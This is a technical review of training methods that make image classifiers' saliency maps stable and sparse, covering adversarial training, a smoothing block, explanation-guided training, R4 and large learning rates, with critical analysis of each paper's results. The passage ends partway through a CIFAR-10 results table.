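Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image near each training image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the prediction loss, $\theta$ the weights, and $\delta$ a perturbation that moves no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

The inner search, known as projected gradient descent (PGD), works like the one in Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), but its only objective is to raise the prediction loss. Each search step moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount and clips the result to the bound. The optimiser then updates the weights using only the perturbed images.

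With pixel values from 0 to 1, Bhusal and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 40 search steps of 0.01. On Imagenette, they used a bound of 1/255, with 20 steps of 2/255. Because each of those steps is twice the bound, it always pushes a pixel to one end of its permitted range, so the search covers only the extremes.

A first-order approximation explains why this training affects saliency maps at all. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, replace the loss near $x$ with a straight-line estimate. The worst perturbation then moves each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

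$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L(x)\|_1.$$

For a small perturbation bound, adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient. For cross-entropy loss, this gradient is $-\nabla p/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, so the penalty also shrinks the saliency map for $p$. Gong and colleagues multiply by $p$ instead of dividing by it, but the difference is small once the network fits the training data and $p$ is close to 1. Penalties on absolute values tend to push small entries to zero, which is why adversarially trained networks have sparse maps.

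### Stable outputs with unstable gradients

The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot within the bound, and then a stable prediction is little evidence that the map is stable. For example, if $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$, the output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but the slope, $1+\cos(100x)$, swings between 0 and 2 every time $x$ moves by about 0.03.

With a bound of 0.1, the inner search can raise the output by about 0.1 by increasing $x$. Removing the ripple would lower that worst case by at most 0.01, so training does little to remove it. If every pixel of an image had its own ripple, the pixels' relative scores would change with each tiny shift of the image while the prediction stayed the same. RAR penalises these changes because it sums the absolute values of the attributions, whereas in adversarial training positive and negative attributions cancel.

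### The smoothing block

Ripples of this kind can start inside the network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations that records where in the image the filter responded. Sharp local fluctuations in these grids carry over to the input gradient. Bhusal and colleagues try to dampen them with a block that does three things to a stack of feature maps $A$:

- It blurs each map separately with a fixed 3×3 Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, which replaces each activation with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours.
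- It mixes the blurred maps at each location with a 1×1 convolution, whose weights the network learns.
- It adds the result to the original, unblurred maps.

In one formula,

$$\text{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big).$$

The method inserts one block after the first convolutional or residual block, then uses adversarial training as before. It adds no new term to the loss, and the gradients of the inner search pass through the inserted block.

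The block adds the blurred maps to the originals, so fine detail remains. Suppose the 1×1 convolution multiplies each map by $c$. Broad patterns survive the blur and become $1+c$ times as strong, while very fine patterns mostly vanish in the blur and keep nearly their original strength. With $c=1$, this roughly halves the strength of fine detail relative to broad patterns. With $c=-0.5$, the block sharpens the maps instead. The loss does not prevent this, so the block makes smoothing easy to learn but does not enforce it.

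### Accuracy and sparsity

The three networks are a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette. Sparsity here means the Gini index of the map. With the absolute scores $\phi_{(1)}\le\dots\le\phi_{(d)}$ in ascending order, it is

$$1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

The index is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when one pixel has the entire score. It is 0.45 for a four-pixel map of $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7)$ and about 0.41 for a large map of normally distributed random noise. The last column gives the index for input-gradient maps.

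| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 |
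| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 |

On the two datasets of small images, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points and makes the maps much sparser, and smoothing changes neither by much. The results are far worse on Imagenette, where adversarial training lowers accuracy by 25.5 points and smoothing lowers it by another 4.2, so the smoothed network gets a third of the clean images wrong. Yet accuracy under attack is barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and the maps are hardly any sparser.

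That loss is surprisingly large for a bound of 1/255. Gong and colleagues also trained on Imagenette, using an EfficientNet and a single attack step. They set the bound at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 standard deviations of the pixel values, or roughly 0.6, 3 and 6 on the 0–255 scale if the standard deviation is a quarter of the pixel range. Accuracy was 89.0% without adversarial training and 90.5%, 84.1% and 78.9% with it. Their widest bound, about six times that of the 2026 experiment, therefore lowered accuracy by 10 points rather than 25. The networks and attacks differ, but the 2026 experiment's training settings probably explain part of its drop.

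### Stability under noise and relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues measured stability on 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. They plotted SSIM between the maps of clean and noisy images against noise strength. On every dataset, ordinary training does worst, adversarial training does better, and adversarial training with smoothing does best. The differences are largest on Imagenette and at moderate to strong noise.

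SSIM can overstate the similarity of sparse maps, because two mostly blank maps match wherever both are blank. Gong and colleagues saw this with a method that deletes low scores from a finished map, which had a high SSIM even though the highlighted regions differed. But sparsity can't explain the improvement on Imagenette, where the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, rose by only 0.03.

The results differ for relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the saliency map by the change in the logits; lower values are better. The last column shows the share of the deterioration under adversarial training that smoothing reverses.

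| Dataset | Map | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 65% |
| | Integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 5% |
| | Integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 52% |
| Imagenette | Input gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 79% |
| | Integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 | 75% |

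Adversarial training raises, and so worsens, ROS in all six rows. Smoothing lowers it in all six, but never to the level of the ordinary network. For input gradients, smoothing removes about two thirds of the increase on Fashion-MNIST but only 0.01 of the 0.22 increase on CIFAR-10. The paper's claim that smoothing "recovers stability" is therefore too strong for input gradients on CIFAR-10. The figures for integrated gradients are uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network and 5.59 instead of 5.57 for Imagenette.

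The paper's tests of other filters suggest how much of this is chance. Its formula sets the Gaussian's standard deviation by image size. For a 32-pixel image it is 5.15 pixels, so wide that the nine weights in the 3×3 window differ by less than 4% and the filter is practically a plain average. Bhusal and colleagues also tested a plain average. If the formula matches their code, the two variants should perform alike apart from random differences between training runs. Yet for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, ROS was 8.56 with the Gaussian and 10.18 with the plain average, which is worse than adversarial training with no smoothing. In five of the six rows, the gap between the two filters is larger than the improvement credited to smoothing.

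A median filter, which replaces each activation with the middle value in its neighbourhood, gave the best ROS for input gradients on Fashion-MNIST (10.01) but the worst for integrated gradients (11.94). Results were most encouraging on Imagenette, where the average and median filters both beat the ordinary network on both kinds of map. For input gradients, the filters scored 2.52 and 2.55, compared with 2.74 for the ordinary network.

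Moving the smoothing block deeper into the CIFAR-10 network did not help. ROS was 0.21 above the ordinary level with the smoothing block after the first residual block, 0.23 after the second and 0.24 after the third, compared with 0.22 without smoothing.

### Why robust networks can score badly on ROS

ROS divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so it can get worse even when the map becomes steadier. For example, if noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10 and its logits by 4, its ROS is 2.5. If adversarial training reduces those changes to 6 and 2, ROS rises to 3, even though the map changes less. Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its output stable, so it may well reduce the change in the logits proportionally more than the change in the map.

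Sparsity also raises ROS, because scores near zero can dominate it and a sparse map has many of them. This fits the results on Imagenette, where sparsity hardly changed and ROS increased least. Bhusal and colleagues do not report the changes in the maps and the logits separately, so readers cannot tell from their figures how much of the deterioration is real.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests of attribution robustness largely ignore how much the model's output differs between the two inputs. A map should change when the network's output changes, so a measure that ignores the output counts changes caused by the network as faults of the attribution method. ROS takes the output into account, but its results are hard to interpret when comparing networks with very different output sensitivity. SSIM more directly measures whether the heat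 map itself stays stable.

### Faithfulness and the human study

Sparse, stable maps are of little use if they highlight the wrong pixels. To check faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, filled the gaps with noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, and averaged the drop in the network's output. A larger drop means the map highlighted pixels that the output depends on.

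For input gradients, smoothing gave the largest drop on all three datasets; on Imagenette it was 0.19, against 0.13 for both other networks. For integrated gradients, smoothing reduced the drop from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST, below the ordinary network's 0.32, and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. Comparing these drops between networks is risky because, as Gong and colleagues point out, they also depend on how confident each network is. Gong and colleagues therefore report only relative drops in their own tests.

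The human study had 65 participants, all graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. For each of ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, they saw one input-gradient map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network produced which map. For each map, they rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and that they trusted the classification because of it.

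| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. Smoothing adds a third of a point for sufficiency but only 0.06 for trust, and its best rating is just above the neutral 3. The preference was clearer when participants saw the three maps side by side, with 58% finding the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible, 27% the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary network's. In their comments, participants called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharp but incomplete.

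Participants in the study never saw how a map changed when the image changed, so their ratings measure how clear and convincing a single map looks, not how stable it is. The ratings also do not cover Imagenette, the dataset where the method reduces accuracy the most.

### Choosing the penalty through the perturbation

In 2024, Gong and colleagues generalised adversarial training by replacing the fixed bound with a charge $h(\delta)$ that grows with the perturbation:

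$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_\delta\ \mathcal L(x+\delta,y;\theta)-h(\delta)\Big].$$

To first order, the inner maximum equals $\mathcal L(x)+h^\star(\nabla_x\mathcal L)$, where

$$h^\star(g)=\max_\delta\ \big[\delta^\top g-h(\delta)\big]$$

is the Fenchel conjugate of $h$. A user can therefore decide which penalty the gradient should receive and work back to the charge that produces it.

One of their gradient penalties is the elastic net, $\epsilon_1\|g\|_1+\epsilon_2\|g\|_2^2$, which adds a squared term to the usual penalty on absolute values. The corresponding perturbation penalty is zero for each pixel that moves by at most $\epsilon_1$, and $(|\delta_i|-\epsilon_1)^2/(4\epsilon_2)$ beyond that. If a pixel's gradient is $g_i>0$, the gain $g_i\delta_i$ minus this penalty is largest at $\delta_i=\epsilon_1+2\epsilon_2g_i$. The gain is then $\epsilon_1g_i+2\epsilon_2g_i^2$ and the perturbation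 penalty is $\epsilon_2g_i^2$, which leaves $\epsilon_1g_i+\epsilon_2g_i^2$, the pixel's term in the elastic net. A second variant, the group norm, limits the length of the perturbation within each patch of the image. The resulting gradient penalty tends to switch whole patches on or off, so the highlighted areas are less scattered.

The best perturbation has a formula, so training can skip the inner search. It computes the gradient once, perturbs the image and updates the weights, which takes about twice as many passes as ordinary training. None of these variants needs annotations.

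The elastic net improves on the plain penalty in stability but not in sparsity. On Imagenette, its best-scoring setting for interpretability reached a Gini index of 0.57 at 87.7% accuracy, while the plain penalty with a small bound reached the same index at 90.5% accuracy. Gong and colleagues tested stability in two ways but show the results only as curves.

One test measured the effect of attacks on the saliency maps of 500 images. Weak attacks severely disrupted the maps of ordinary networks, even when SmoothGrad averaged the gradients, but changed those of adversarially trained networks much less. The elastic net and the group norm did slightly better than the plain penalty. The test was lenient because it compared the top 40% of pixels in each map, and two unrelated maps would share 40% of those by chance.

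In the other test, the team checked whether retraining would give the same explanation. They trained pairs of networks from different initial weights, with about a tenth of the training images exchanged, and compared their saliency maps. Adversarial training made the maps more alike, and the effect was largest with the elastic net. None of the attack-based measures used elsewhere covers this kind of stability, which matters to anyone who updates a model regularly and expects its explanations to stay the same.

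They also added the gradient penalty directly to the ordinary loss, which in their theory is equivalent to adversarial training. In the examples they show, this failed to produce sparse, structured maps. The approximation therefore explains the direction of the effect, but the two methods are not interchangeable.

### Adding guidance about where to look

A network's saliency maps can be stable and still highlight the background, so several methods combine adversarial training with information about which pixels should matter.

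Gong and colleagues' harmonisation variant uses gaze maps recorded while experts looked at photographs of birds. It perturbs the pixels that the experts ignored to raise the loss, which discourages the network from using them. The theory requires positive weights for all pixels, but the team gave the most-watched pixels negative weights because this matched the gaze maps better. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The same training without gaze maps left the overlap between 32% and 34%. The team did not report stability for these birds.

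Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT) tries to do without human annotation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, use Grad-CAM maps $\Phi$. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of one convolutional layer by how much they raise the class score and adds them up into a coarse heat map. With the published weights, the loss is

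$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+0.2\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2\Big]+\mathrm{BCE}\big(\Phi(x),M(x)\big)+\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}.$$

Here $f$ gives the class probabilities and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image. The bracket penalises changes in the prediction and in the map. The next term, a binary cross-entropy, brings the map closer to a guide mask $M$. The last term blends pairs of images from the same class, encourages their maps to blend in the same way, and keeps the maps sparse.

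The guide mask is the greyscale version of the image, so it needs no labelling, but it highlights bright areas whether or not they are important. For a black dog on snow, it would direct the network to the snow. When human-labelled masks replaced the greyscale images, accuracy on photographs from a different source rose from 39.0% to 45.4% in one case and from 46.6% to 56.8% in another.

EGAT's inner search looks for an image that maximises the prediction loss, and the map penalty applies only to the image found. That image may not be the one whose map changes most, so training may never include the most damaging attribution attacks.

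On eight photo datasets, EGAT's accuracy on clean images was between 1.1 points lower and 2.6 points higher than with ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy was 42% to 98%, compared with 4% to 39% for ordinary training. Removing the guide mask left accuracy under attack about the same on most datasets and raised it from 55% to 62% on one, so this robustness comes from the adversarial term.

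The mask had mixed effects on the explanations. Chen and colleagues measured how far the class probability fell when they removed the highlighted region (a larger fall is better) and when they kept only that region (a smaller fall is better). The mask improved the first measure on four of the eight datasets and the second on only two.

The only evidence that the maps are stable is a set of heat maps for three images before and after an attack. EGAT's maps stay on the dog in all three, but the paper gives no measurements of stability and no test without the map penalty. It reports that training time rises by only 16%, which is hard to reconcile with an inner search, since even one attack step roughly doubles the number of passes through the network. The comparison is presumably with another slow method.

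### Keeping the gradient small on irrelevant pixels

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, start from shortcut learning, where a network relies on an incidental clue. In a dataset of skin lesions, for example, about half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, and an ordinary network learns to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. An older method from 2017, "right for the right reasons", penalises the input gradient on pixels that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. The penalty applies only at the training image itself, so the gradient can be small there and large a short distance away. The new method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient nearby:

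$$\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_xf(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on irrelevant features and 0 on relevant ones. It appears twice, so the search changes only irrelevant features and the penalty counts only their gradients.

Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so the method approximates it in three ways. Rand-R4 tries random perturbations and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches by gradient steps, and both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 computes lower and upper bounds for every quantity in the forward and backward passes, which gives an upper bound on the true maximum. The formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at $x$, not how large it is. Taken literally, they would assign no penalty to a network with a large but constant gradient on the irrelevant pixels, even though the method is meant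 to prevent reliance on those pixels.

The main results concern shortcuts. In Decoy MNIST, a grey patch in the corner reveals the digit during training but is random in the test set. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% |
| Right for the right reasons | 85.4% | 63.0% |
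| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 78.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 66.7% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 71.5% |

Unlike the other guided methods, R4 has a numerical measure of stability. Ghitu and colleagues compute the width of the range that the gradient on the masked features could cover within the bound. On Decoy MNIST, this width was about 500 for the ordinary network, 4.4 for the 2017 method, 2.0 for Adv-R4 and 0.93 for Cert-R4. On a skin-image dataset with artificial patches, it fell from 6,700 to 1.3 with Cert-R4, but only to 3,500 with Adv-R4. The measure favours Cert-R4, which trains on the same limits. Because these limits are loose, a wide range does not prove that the map is unstable.

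On Decoy MNIST, the published ratios imply that Cert-R4 also narrowed the range on the relevant pixels by a factor of about 9, although the penalty doesn't apply to them. On the real skin lesions, the range on masked features, which a user hopes to see blank, rose from 0.42 with ordinary training to 0.90 with Cert-R4, while accuracy on the worst group rose by 20 points. The 2017 method had by far the narrowest range there, 0.0017, but Ghitu and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming insensitive to the relevant pixels too.

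Making the masks is the main practical burden. R4 still worked well when only 20% of the training images had masks. Masks that were too small did little harm, but masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppress features the network should use. An annotator with limited time would therefore do better to mark fewer images and mark them carefully.

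## Using a larger learning rate instead of a penalty

The training methods described so far each add a penalty, an inner attack, a smoother activation or a mask. In a May 2026 preprint, Mehrpanah and colleagues changed only the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each update moves the weights. They raised it close to the point where training diverges and call the effect implicit curvature regularisation. On a ResNet-50, a learning rate 100 times as large cut the attribution sensitivity of input-gradient maps from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%.

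Their explanation is that large learning rates lead training to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect, and that this flatness limits how strongly the network responds to its input.

### Why large steps lead to flat regions

Suppose the loss near a minimum depends on a single weight as $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $w$ with $(1-\eta a)w$ at each step. With $\eta=0.1$ and $a=15$, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With $a=25$, the factor is −1.5, and each step moves the weight farther from the minimum. In general, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is at most $2/\eta$. With many weights, this limit applies to the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights. The earlier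 sections used the Hessian with respect to the inputs instead.

Networks tend to move towards this limit during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps and saw its sharpness rise from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. With ordinary step sizes, sharpness rises to $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates but keeps falling over longer periods. They call this the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in mid-training, the sharpness immediately began rising towards the new, higher limit. A larger step size therefore keeps sharpness to a lower limit.

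Those experiments used the whole training set for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses small random batches, and under SGD the sharpness does not level off at a particular value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a stricter limit for SGD. The one-weight case shows where it comes from. If each training example $i$ has its own curvature $a_i$, a step on a random example multiplies the average squared error by

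$$\mathbb E\big[(1-\eta a_i)^2\big] = 1-2\eta\,\mathbb E[a_i]+\eta^2\,\mathbb E[a_i^2].$$

This stays at or below 1 only if $\eta\,\mathbb E[a_i^2]\le 2\,\mathbb E[a_i]$. Because $\mathbb E[a_i^2]$ is at least $(\mathbb E[a_i])^2$, the average curvature can be at most $2/\eta$. With many weights, the limit applies to the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. At $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. A minimum with curvature 1 in each of 100 directions is then stable for gradient descent, because each curvature is below 20, but not for SGD, because the trace is 100.

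Wu and Su assume a batch of one example, squared loss and a network that fits the training data perfectly. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that the largest stable learning rate never falls as the batch grows. A learning rate close to this limit for one batch size may therefore be well below it for another, and Mehrpanah and colleagues don't include the batch size in the settings they list.

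### From the weights to the input

The first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so changing those weights and changing the input affect the rest of the network in similar ways. Write the network as $f(x)=u(Wx)$, where $W$ holds the first-layer weights and $r$ is the gradient of $u$. The gradient with respect to the weights is $r x^\top$ and the gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top r$. This gives

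$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \|W\|\,\|r\| = \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

The same reasoning works for every later layer. Adding up the layers gives the inequality that Mehrpanah and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$c(x)\,\|\nabla_x z\|^2 \le \|\nabla_\theta z\|^2, \qquad c(x)=\sum_{l}\frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}\|^2}.$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $h_{l-1}$ is the input to layer $l$, and $\theta_l$ is that layer's weights. For squared loss near a perfect fit, averaging the right-hand side over the training data gives the trace that SGD limits to $2/\eta$, so the average of $\|\nabla_x z\|^2$ is at most about $2/(c\,\eta)$. The ResNet-50 experiment raises $\eta$ from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers $2/\eta$ from 400 to 4.

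Proposition 1 of the paper concludes that, on average, the larger of two learning rates gives an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no larger. It makes three assumptions:

- SGD with a constant learning rate has nearly converged to a stable minimum.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in the weights and the inputs.
- The factor $c(x)$ doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

Without the first assumption, the limit on the trace may not hold. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore exclude early training, highly unstable training and adaptive optimisers, whose noise differs from that of SGD. In practice the effect seems to start sooner, since higher learning rates gave lower sensitivity well before convergence when they trained a three-layer network on MNIST.

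ReLU networks, including the ResNet-50 with the largest reported gain, do not satisfy the second assumption. Their gradients jump at the kinks even when log-probabilities replace logits.

The third assumption is necessary because flatness depends on how the weights represent a function. For example, the function $f(x)=abx$ has two weights, $a$ and $b$. With $a=b=1$, the squared gradient with respect to the weights is $(a^2+b^2)x^2=2x^2$. With $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, it is about $100x^2$, although the function and its saliency map are the same. The factor $c(x)$ also becomes 50 times as large, which cancels the difference. If a larger learning rate only made training find a flatter representation of the same function, $c(x)$ would fall with the trace and the map would be no more stable. On the MNIST network, $c(x)$ rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training, but the paper doesn't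 report this check for larger networks.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Adding the same vector to every row of a classifier's last weight matrix shifts all logits equally, so the predictions stay the same, but it can make a common approximation of flatness arbitrarily large.

### Gaps in the argument

Even if the three assumptions hold, the proof compares two upper limits, and the network with the lower limit need not have the lower curvature. Each curvature equals its limit minus some slack, which, according to the proof, shrinks as the learning rate rises. This works against the conclusion, which holds only if the slack shrinks by less than the limit does. For example, with $c=1$, a limit of 400 with a slack of 398 gives a curvature of 2, while a limit of 4 with a slack of 1 gives 3. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the trace follows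 $2/\eta$ closely in practice, but the inequality between weights and inputs also has slack.

The proof also limits the size of the input gradient, but not how much the saliency map changes direction. With two classes, the part of the input Hessian that it limits is the matrix $p(1-p)\,gg^\top$ from the section on curvature, where $p$ is now the probability of the predicted class and $g$ is the gradient of its logit minus the other class's logit. The saliency map is $(1-p)\,g$. Multiplying the matrix by any input change gives a multiple of $g$, so this part of the Hessian can change the map's length but not its direction. Only the rest of the Hessian can change the direction. The proof drops the rest as negligible when $p$ is close to 1, but the map and the part the proof keeps shrink just as fast as the part it drops. With ten classes, the part it keeps can also change the map's direction,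 but the dropped part still matters.

In practice, small gradients often come with low curvature. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a gradient penalty and adversarial training each improved normalised curvature by more than three orders of magnitude. The theory therefore makes the effect of the learning rate plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

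### Six methods on Imagenette

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on Imagenette. They compared a larger learning rate with five other methods and a baseline. One of the five, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), is designed to find flat regions of the loss directly. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Earlier sections covered the other four: an explicit penalty on the squared size of the input gradient, adversarial training, a smoother activation put in before training, and one put in after training.

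Training stopped once the loss reached a set threshold, so that the networks fitted the training data about equally well. The table gives accuracy and the average attribution sensitivity of input-gradient maps for 500 images. The ± figures are the published spreads.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 67% | 0.11 |
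| Smooth activation before training | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 68% | 0.08 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 73% | 0.07 |

On the ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The larger learning rate, the explicit penalty and the smooth activation before training are statistically tied on stability. The larger learning rate is 8 points more accurate than the smooth activation. The penalty is 1 point more accurate than the larger learning rate but takes about four times as long to train. SAM and adversarial training need about twice as many passes per step as ordinary training.

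The spreads are wide. With the larger learning rate, the spread is more than twice the average, so most maps probably barely change while a few still change a great deal. The significance tests use the 500 images as their sample, so they show that these particular networks differ, but not how much retraining would change the ranking.

SAM's result fits poorly with the flatness explanation. SAM optimizes for flat regions directly, but it only halved the sensitivity on the ResNet-50 and made no significant difference on the transformer. Its search radius may have been too small, or the larger learning rate may work partly through something other than flatness.

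The adversarial training here was very weak. Perturbations on the ResNet-50 were limited to 0.0001, which is at most about a fortieth of one step on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The two images in each training pair were therefore almost identical. The published objective adds the loss on the perturbed image to the loss on the original. If the code does the same, this nearly doubles the loss, which in SGD has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Some of the gain from adversarial training may therefore also come from a larger effective learning rate.

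On the ViT-B/16, the larger learning rate lowered sensitivity only from 0.11 to 0.07, a difference smaller than the baseline's spread of 0.05. The baseline also uses ReLU, whereas vision transformers normally use GELU, and the network trained with GELU already had a sensitivity of 0.07. Compared with the GELU network, the larger learning rate therefore improved accuracy by 10 points but did not improve stability.

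Transformers also needed a modified procedure, because training diverged when the whole network used one large learning rate. The curvature of the final classification layer grows with the squared norm of the features it receives, and vision transformers produce features with large norms. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore used a learning rate of 0.1 for the main part of the transformer and 0.01 for the classification layer. The baseline used 0.001 throughout.

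### How the baseline got its learning rate

According to the paper's appendix, the team deliberately set the baseline's learning rate below the edge of stability because several of the rival methods diverge at higher rates, and they wanted one rate at which all of them could train. For the ResNet-50, the baseline rate was 0.005 and the larger rate was 0.5. The team then tuned each rival method's own setting, such as the penalty's weight, at the low rate.

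This makes the comparison between the rival methods fair, but it overstates the gain a user should expect. The rate of 0.5 also gave 6 points more accuracy than 0.005, so someone tuning the learning rate for accuracy would probably move towards it anyway and get much of the stability. The baseline's 77% accuracy is low for Imagenette, where the ordinary networks of Gong and colleagues and of Bhusal and colleagues reached 89% and 96%, although pretraining could explain part of that difference. The gain of 0.51 in sensitivity is therefore relative to a cautiously trained network. It would be more useful to practitioners to compare against a network tuned only for accuracy, and to give each rival method its own best learning rate.

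A user can try learning rates spaced by a constant factor until training diverges, then choose among the high ones by accuracy and measured stability. The highest rate at which the model still trains is not always the best. In the ResNet-50 experiments, average sensitivity rose again at excessively large rates. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) describes a possible reason in a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. If no minimum is flat enough for the step size, gradient descent keeps moving around the flattest ones without converging.

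### Random changes and other datasets

The gain was smaller under random changes to the image. On the ResNet-50, the sensitivity of input-gradient maps fell from 0.23 in the baseline to 0.15 with the larger learning rate. The explicit penalty, SAM and the smooth activation before training also reached 0.15.

With the larger learning rate, random changes moved the maps more (0.15) than the attack did (0.10). For the baseline's integrated-gradients maps, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10. A search for the worst change should move the maps at least as much as a random change of the same size, so either the random changes were larger or the attack was too weak. The attack took ten steps of 0.01 within a permitted radius of 1, so if the step size is the distance moved, it covered at most a tenth of that radius. The sensitivities in the table above may therefore be well below the true worst case.

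The larger learning rate also made other kinds of saliency map on the ResNet-50 more stable under the attack. Sensitivity fell from 0.10 to 0.05 for integrated gradients and from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM. In this test, switching from input gradients to integrated gradients on the baseline model gave the same sensitivity (0.10) as keeping input gradients and retraining with the larger learning rate.

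The ranking was quite different on CIFAR-10, where the team used smaller networks:

| Training | ResNet-18, input gradient | ResNet-18, integrated gradients | ViT-Tiny, input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Smooth activation before training | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Smooth activation after training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
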